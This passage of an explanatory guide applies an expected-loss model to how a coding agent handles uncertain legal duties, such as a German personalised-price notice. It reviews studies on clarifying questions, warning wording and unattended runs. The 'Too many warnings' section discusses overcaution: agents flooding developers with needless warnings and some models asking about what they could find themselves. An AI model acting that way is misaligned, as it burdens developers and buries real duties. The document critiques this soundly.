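| Comply | c | 40 |

The shop bears the cost of the warning, w, whether or not the rule applies. If the rule applies, the added cost is c if the developer acts on the warning and L if they don't. The formula for asking has the same structure.

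The last column uses L = 1000, c = 40, w = 2, q = 20, h = 0.6 and r = 0.95. The unit could be euros or minutes, as long as it is the same throughout. Each threshold is the value of p at which neighbouring costs are equal. For example, 1000p equals 2 + 424p when p is about 0.35%.

| Chance that the rule applies | Cheapest action |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.35% | Carry on |
| 0.35% to 5.4% | Warn |
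| 5.4% to 23% | Ask |
| Above 23% | Comply |

At 82%, complying has the lowest loss, 40, followed by asking, at 92. The agent should therefore add the disclosure line to the checkout. It should also tell the developer that it did so and why, so that a developer who knows the shop sells only in Chile can correct it.

At 13%, asking costs 31, complying 40, warning 57 and carrying on 130. The agent should ask, but complying would be only slightly worse.

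L has to include the harm to the people the rule protects. Horvitz counted only the user's interests, which made sense for a calendar. A price notice is meant to protect customers in Hamburg, who aren't part of the conversation. Suppose the agent counted only the developer's likely fine and put L at 100. At a probability of 13%, a warning would then have the lowest expected loss, at 10, compared with 13 for carrying on and 26 for asking. A warning would be the right choice if the total harm were also 100, perhaps because the shop is trying the discounts on a few dozen customers.

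### Testing the assumptions

Since the values are invented, the agent should check whether a plausible change would alter its decision. This table changes one value at a time:

| Change | Cheapest at 13% | Cheapest at 82% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ask | Comply |
| Less harm (L = 100) | Warn | Comply |
| Developers usually act on warnings (h = 0.9) | Warn | Comply |
| The developer may not know the answer (r = 0.8) | Comply | Comply |
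| Complying is ten times as expensive (c = 400) | Ask | Ask |

The decision to comply at 82% stays the same under most of these changes, but the decision to ask at 13% changes easily. The same is true when the probabilities vary. If the clues partly overlap, the priors in the last section gave probabilities from 45% to 95%, and complying has the lowest expected loss throughout that range. If the clues came from one template, the range was 3% to 37%, so the best action might be to warn, ask or comply. In that case, the agent can choose the action whose mistakes are easiest to undo.

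The amount of work that complying would take needs the most thought. Adding one line at the checkout is easy, but moving a payment company's stored data to India is a large job. An agent shouldn't start that kind of work on a guess, even a fairly confident one.

The formula also assumes that complying does no harm where the rule doesn't apply. A notice about personalised prices is probably harmless in Chile, but an age check may require the shop to collect every customer's date of birth, which creates a privacy risk. The agent should include that risk in the formula as a downside of complying.

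Meeting the stricter rule everywhere isn't always possible, either. For example, New York's prescribed English wording might not properly inform German customers.

The agent also shouldn't use the formula to excuse breaking the law. If complying costs more than L, carrying on is the cheapest option under the formula even when p is 100%. An agent that is confident a duty applies should report the duty, however expensive it is to comply.

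### What happens when agents ask

No published study appears to have measured how often developers can say where their software is used. Several studies have tested whether coding agents benefit from asking about other missing details, usually with a language model simulating the user.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) took reports of software bugs and removed information such as error messages and expected behaviour. In 700 tests, removing these details cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. The researchers then trained CLARITI, a small model that does nothing but write questions for the agent to ask before it starts:

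| Questions from | Questions per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

The researchers trained CLARITI with a reward for asking questions that users could answer, defined as those whose answers were in the full report. "Which Python version?" is answerable, but "What is the optimal version?" isn't. Without that reward, the success rate fell to 24.4%, little better than with no questions. The researchers think unanswerable questions fill the agent's context with useless material.

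Even CLARITI's questions were answerable only 37% of the time, far below the invented value of 0.95 for r. A shop's owner will usually know which countries it sells to, but a contractor fixing the checkout may not. In that case, the agent may do better to ask the contractor who would know.

In Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, the tasks came from 100 jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. Nine current models questioned a simulated client and then built the software. The best, GPT-6 Astra, passed every test on 67 jobs, and the weakest, GLM-5.3 Flash, on 39. The researchers measured the effect of asking on two of the models:

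| What the agent could find out | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the client | 6% | 5% |
| Answers to questions asked while coding | 26% | 13% |
| Answers to questions asked before coding | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Asking helped a great deal, and it helped more before coding than during it. Li and colleagues suggest that agents that learn new facts halfway through may confuse their old assumptions with the current requirements. If so, the shoe shop's agent should look for clues about customers before it writes the discount code, so that it can ask any questions early.

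The models described a requirement incorrectly 3% to 6% of the time even after the client had fully explained it. They also stopped asking too soon, when they had obtained on average only a third to a half of the requirements that the original request had left out.

Whether an agent asks depends heavily on the model and its instructions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave six models a mixture of complete and incomplete bug reports. When told that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 44% of the incomplete reports. When strongly encouraged to ask, it failed to do so on 18% of them and asked needlessly on 3% of the complete ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Llama 3.1 70B, when encouraged, asked on more than 90% of the complete reports.

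The two Claude Sonnet models in that study explored the code first and asked only for information they couldn't find there. Other models asked for details such as file locations, which they could have found themselves. The shoe shop's agent should likewise read the delivery list before asking where the shop delivers.

The *Ambig-SWE* models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer agents may ask more readily. In 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to a summary reposted by CFA UK, a body for investment professionals. The software company Cosmic gives the figures as 16.4% and 7.1% of turns. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports that 35% of the stops were to offer a choice of approaches and 13% were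 to clarify a vague request. These figures don't show whether the agent asked when it should have.

There is a little evidence that people don't mind good questions. In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) had undergraduate research assistants compare two coding assistants, one of which was trained to ask about unclear requests. The participants preferred that assistant's final answers about 80% of the time. However, the assistants ran on a very small model, and the participants judged prepared examples, so the questions didn't interrupt their own work.

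### What model developers ask for

Companies that make language models publish general guidance on how the models should handle assumptions. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and ask "clarifying questions as appropriate". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents are expected to fill in missing details themselves while controlling real-world side effects.

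*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator thezvi, lists two relevant headings from the February 2025 version: "Highlight possible misalignments" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Both were guidelines, OpenAI's term for defaults that a user can override through context alone. A developer who asks only for code may therefore override them without mentioning law. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in October 2026, including its guidance on human intent and side effects, so the current wording may differ.

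In its constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to volunteer information that a user would probably want. For example, if Claude finds other bugs while fixing the one it was asked about, Anthropic wants it to point them out but not necessarily fix them.

In that example, the agent can reasonably comply by adding the price notice, because the notice is part of the discount feature that the developer requested. If the agent also notices that the shop's privacy policy is out of date, it should warn the developer and leave the policy alone.

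### Asking a question the developer can answer

The agent should ask "Which countries' customers will see these prices?" rather than "Which law governs these prices?" The developer may be able to answer the first without looking anything up. The second calls for a legal conclusion, and a developer might well reply "Delaware" because the terms specify it.

Asking where the customers are also covers more rules than asking only about German law. If the answer is "Germany, Austria and the US", the agent knows that it needs the European notice and should look into New York's.

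It helps to explain what the answer will change and what the agent will do without one:

> Which countries' customers will see these personalised prices? The shop has German text and German VAT, but both came with the template. Shops that sell to consumers in Germany have to show a notice before the customer orders, and New York requires a different one. If you're not sure, I'll add the German notice with a setting to turn it off.

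A developer can answer that question in a few words. Ten questions about markets, company structure and data storage would take much longer, and most of the answers wouldn't affect the discount feature.

An agent shouldn't record a developer's silence as confirmation. It can set a time limit on a question, and if the developer hasn't answered by then, it should choose the remaining action with the lowest expected loss. LookOut's questions, for example, disappeared after a while if the user ignored them, and it waited longer when it estimated that the user probably wanted help.

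### Writing a conditional warning

Suppose the total harm really is small and the agent decides to leave a warning. This would be a poor one:

> Warning: this feature violates the GDPR and German law. Consult a lawyer before proceeding.

The agent doesn't know whether the shop sells in Germany, so it can't know whether the feature violates anything. Even a lawyer would have to ask the shop whether it has German customers. The agent has also named the wrong law, because the notice requirement comes from consumer law.

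This is better:

> The German text and 19% VAT rate came with the shop template, so I can't tell whether the shop sells in Germany. If it does, it has to tell consumers, before they order, that it personalised the price through automated decision-making. The checkout doesn't do this yet. Whoever manages the delivery list can confirm where the shop sells.

The warning includes the evidence, the condition, the duty and the person who can settle the matter, but no claim that the code is illegal. A developer who knows that the shop sells only in Chile can dismiss the warning after its second sentence, and one who knows that the shop sells in Germany learns what is missing.

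A warning such as "Please ensure that this feature complies with all applicable laws" avoids making a false accusation, but the developer learns nothing from it because it applies to every feature in every shop.

One of Horvitz's principles was that a program should do less, but do it correctly, when it is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't work out the date of a meeting, it showed the user the most relevant week. A conditional warning follows the same principle, because the agent describes the duty accurately and leaves the missing fact to somebody who knows it.

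Curran and colleagues found that models often misdescribe real statutes, so an agent that can't look up the current law should make its warning less specific, for example "Germany may require a notice here".

### Where to put the warning

A warning works only if somebody who can act on it reads it in time. It is usually best placed in the agent's final summary or in the description of the pull request, where colleagues review the change before accepting it. It should come right after the account of what the agent changed, or before it if the shop shouldn't release the feature until somebody has settled the matter.

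A short comment beside the pricing code is a useful addition to a summary in the chat window, which may be gone by the next day. Whoever edits the price next will see the comment. It shouldn't be the only warning, since a developer who trusts the agent may never open that file.

Other places to put the warning are worse. People rarely read an agent's command log, and a new file called LEGAL_NOTES.md might go unopened for years. Text on the shop's pages would reach customers, who can't do anything about the missing notice.

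### Unattended runs

In an unattended run, the agent cannot ask because nobody is available to answer. With the original values, warning is the best option up to about 9%, and complying is best above that. At 13%, the agent should add the notice, although it would have asked a developer if one had been present.

The threshold drops further if nobody will read the warning before the feature goes live, as can happen when a team releases changes automatically once the tests pass. If this lowers h from 0.6 to 0.2, complying becomes the best option at about 5%.

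This works for the notice because it is small and easy to remove. The agent can put it behind a setting, leave the setting on and mention it at the top of its report. In its constitution, Anthropic similarly advises making choices clear and reversible during long autonomous tasks, and continuing to work where possible. If a step is hard to reverse, such as emailing personalised offers to every customer, the agent should prepare it but leave it for a person to start.

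The agent should still put its question in the report, which might begin, "I added a German price notice because I couldn't confirm where the shop sells. Which countries' customers will see these prices?" The developer can reply the next morning, and the agent doesn't lose a night's work waiting.

A user may still be watching when an agent can act without approval. According to CFA UK, new users of Claude Code auto-approved all its actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Anthropic found that the experienced users also interrupted more often, so many of them were evidently watching. So an agent with permission to act should still try asking unless it knows that nobody is there.

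### Recording the answer

Once the developer has answered, the agent should offer to record the answer where the next agent will look, such as the AGENTS.md file:

```
Customers: consumers in Germany and Austria.
Confirmed by the shop's owner on 7 October 2026.
No delivery to the United States.
Check again if the delivery list changes.
```

This entry records facts about the shop and who confirmed them. It leaves out conclusions such as "EU law applies, US law doesn't", because the law may change or the next feature may fall under a rule with a different connecting factor. If the agent is guessing, it should label the entry as an assumption.

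If five tasks would otherwise have raised the same question, recording the answer reduces the loss from asking from 20 to 4 per task. Asking is then the action with the lowest loss from about 0.6% to 41%, compared with 5.4% to 23% before. An agent that expects more work on the shop should therefore ask earlier than it would under the original thresholds.

### Too many warnings

With the original values, a warning is worth leaving even if the rule has only a 1% chance of applying. An agent that followed this advice for every rule in every country would leave far too many warnings, and about 99 out of 100 would be about rules that didn't apply. The developer would soon stop reading them and miss the one about a real duty.

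Google's engineers had this problem with static analysis, which searches code for mistakes without running it. In an early attempt, they collected the warnings on a separate dashboard, and few developers looked at it. They later showed warnings during code review, when developers were already working on the relevant lines, and added a button for marking a warning as not useful.

In a 2018 account of that work, Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues at Google wrote that they expected fewer than 10% of a check's warnings to be "effective false positives", meaning any warning that the developer took no action on, even if it was technically correct. A warning about German law in the code of a shop that sells only in Chile would count, however carefully the agent worded it.

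Google's limit applied to automatic checks that ran on every change, so it doesn't apply directly to an agent that writes a few remarks by hand. A developer can also dismiss a conditional warning quickly if the condition is clear. But the history suggests w is larger than the few seconds it takes to read one warning, because each needless warning makes developers less likely to heed the next. If w is 10 instead of 2, the threshold for warning rises from 0.35% to about 1.7%.

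The agent can limit the number of warnings by ranking them by how much each saves compared with carrying on, which is ph(L − c) − w. Suppose the agent finds a 13% chance that the German notice applies and a 1% chance that a similar notice applies in some other country. With the original values, the German warning saves 73 and the other saves 4. The agent should report the German notice and either leave out the other or cover it with the question about customers' countries.

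The agent also shouldn't repeat a warning the developer has already dealt with. If the developer replied, "Our lawyers are handling the notices", the agent can record that in AGENTS.md and stop mentioning the notices unless a later change raises a new issue.

### The objection that this is unwanted legal advice

Some developers will object that they asked for a discount feature and got a lecture on consumer law. The agent isn't a lawyer, it may be wrong, and many places restrict who may give legal advice. The guidance for models gives this objection some support, since one heading thezvi lists is "Provide information without giving regulated advice".

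The good warning above stays on, or close to, the information side of that line. The agent describes a general duty and the condition for it, and leaves the developer to decide whether the condition is met. If the agent said "Your shop is breaking German law", it would be applying the law to one business, which is much closer to what a lawyer does. The boundary varies by place and isn't always clear, so an agent should be especially careful when a developer asks directly whether something is legal.

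A programmer who had built checkouts for German shops would probably mention the notice to a colleague, and few people would call that legal advice. The colleague would want to know before the release, when adding it takes one line of code.

The more serious part of the objection is that the agent may be wrong. A developer who trusts a wrong remark may add a pointless notice or, worse, assume that the agent has checked everything else. The agent can make that assumption less likely by stating what it checked, for example "I checked only the rules on personalised prices". Saying nothing avoids wrong remarks, but if the shop does sell in Germany, its customers won't learn that it set their prices individually.
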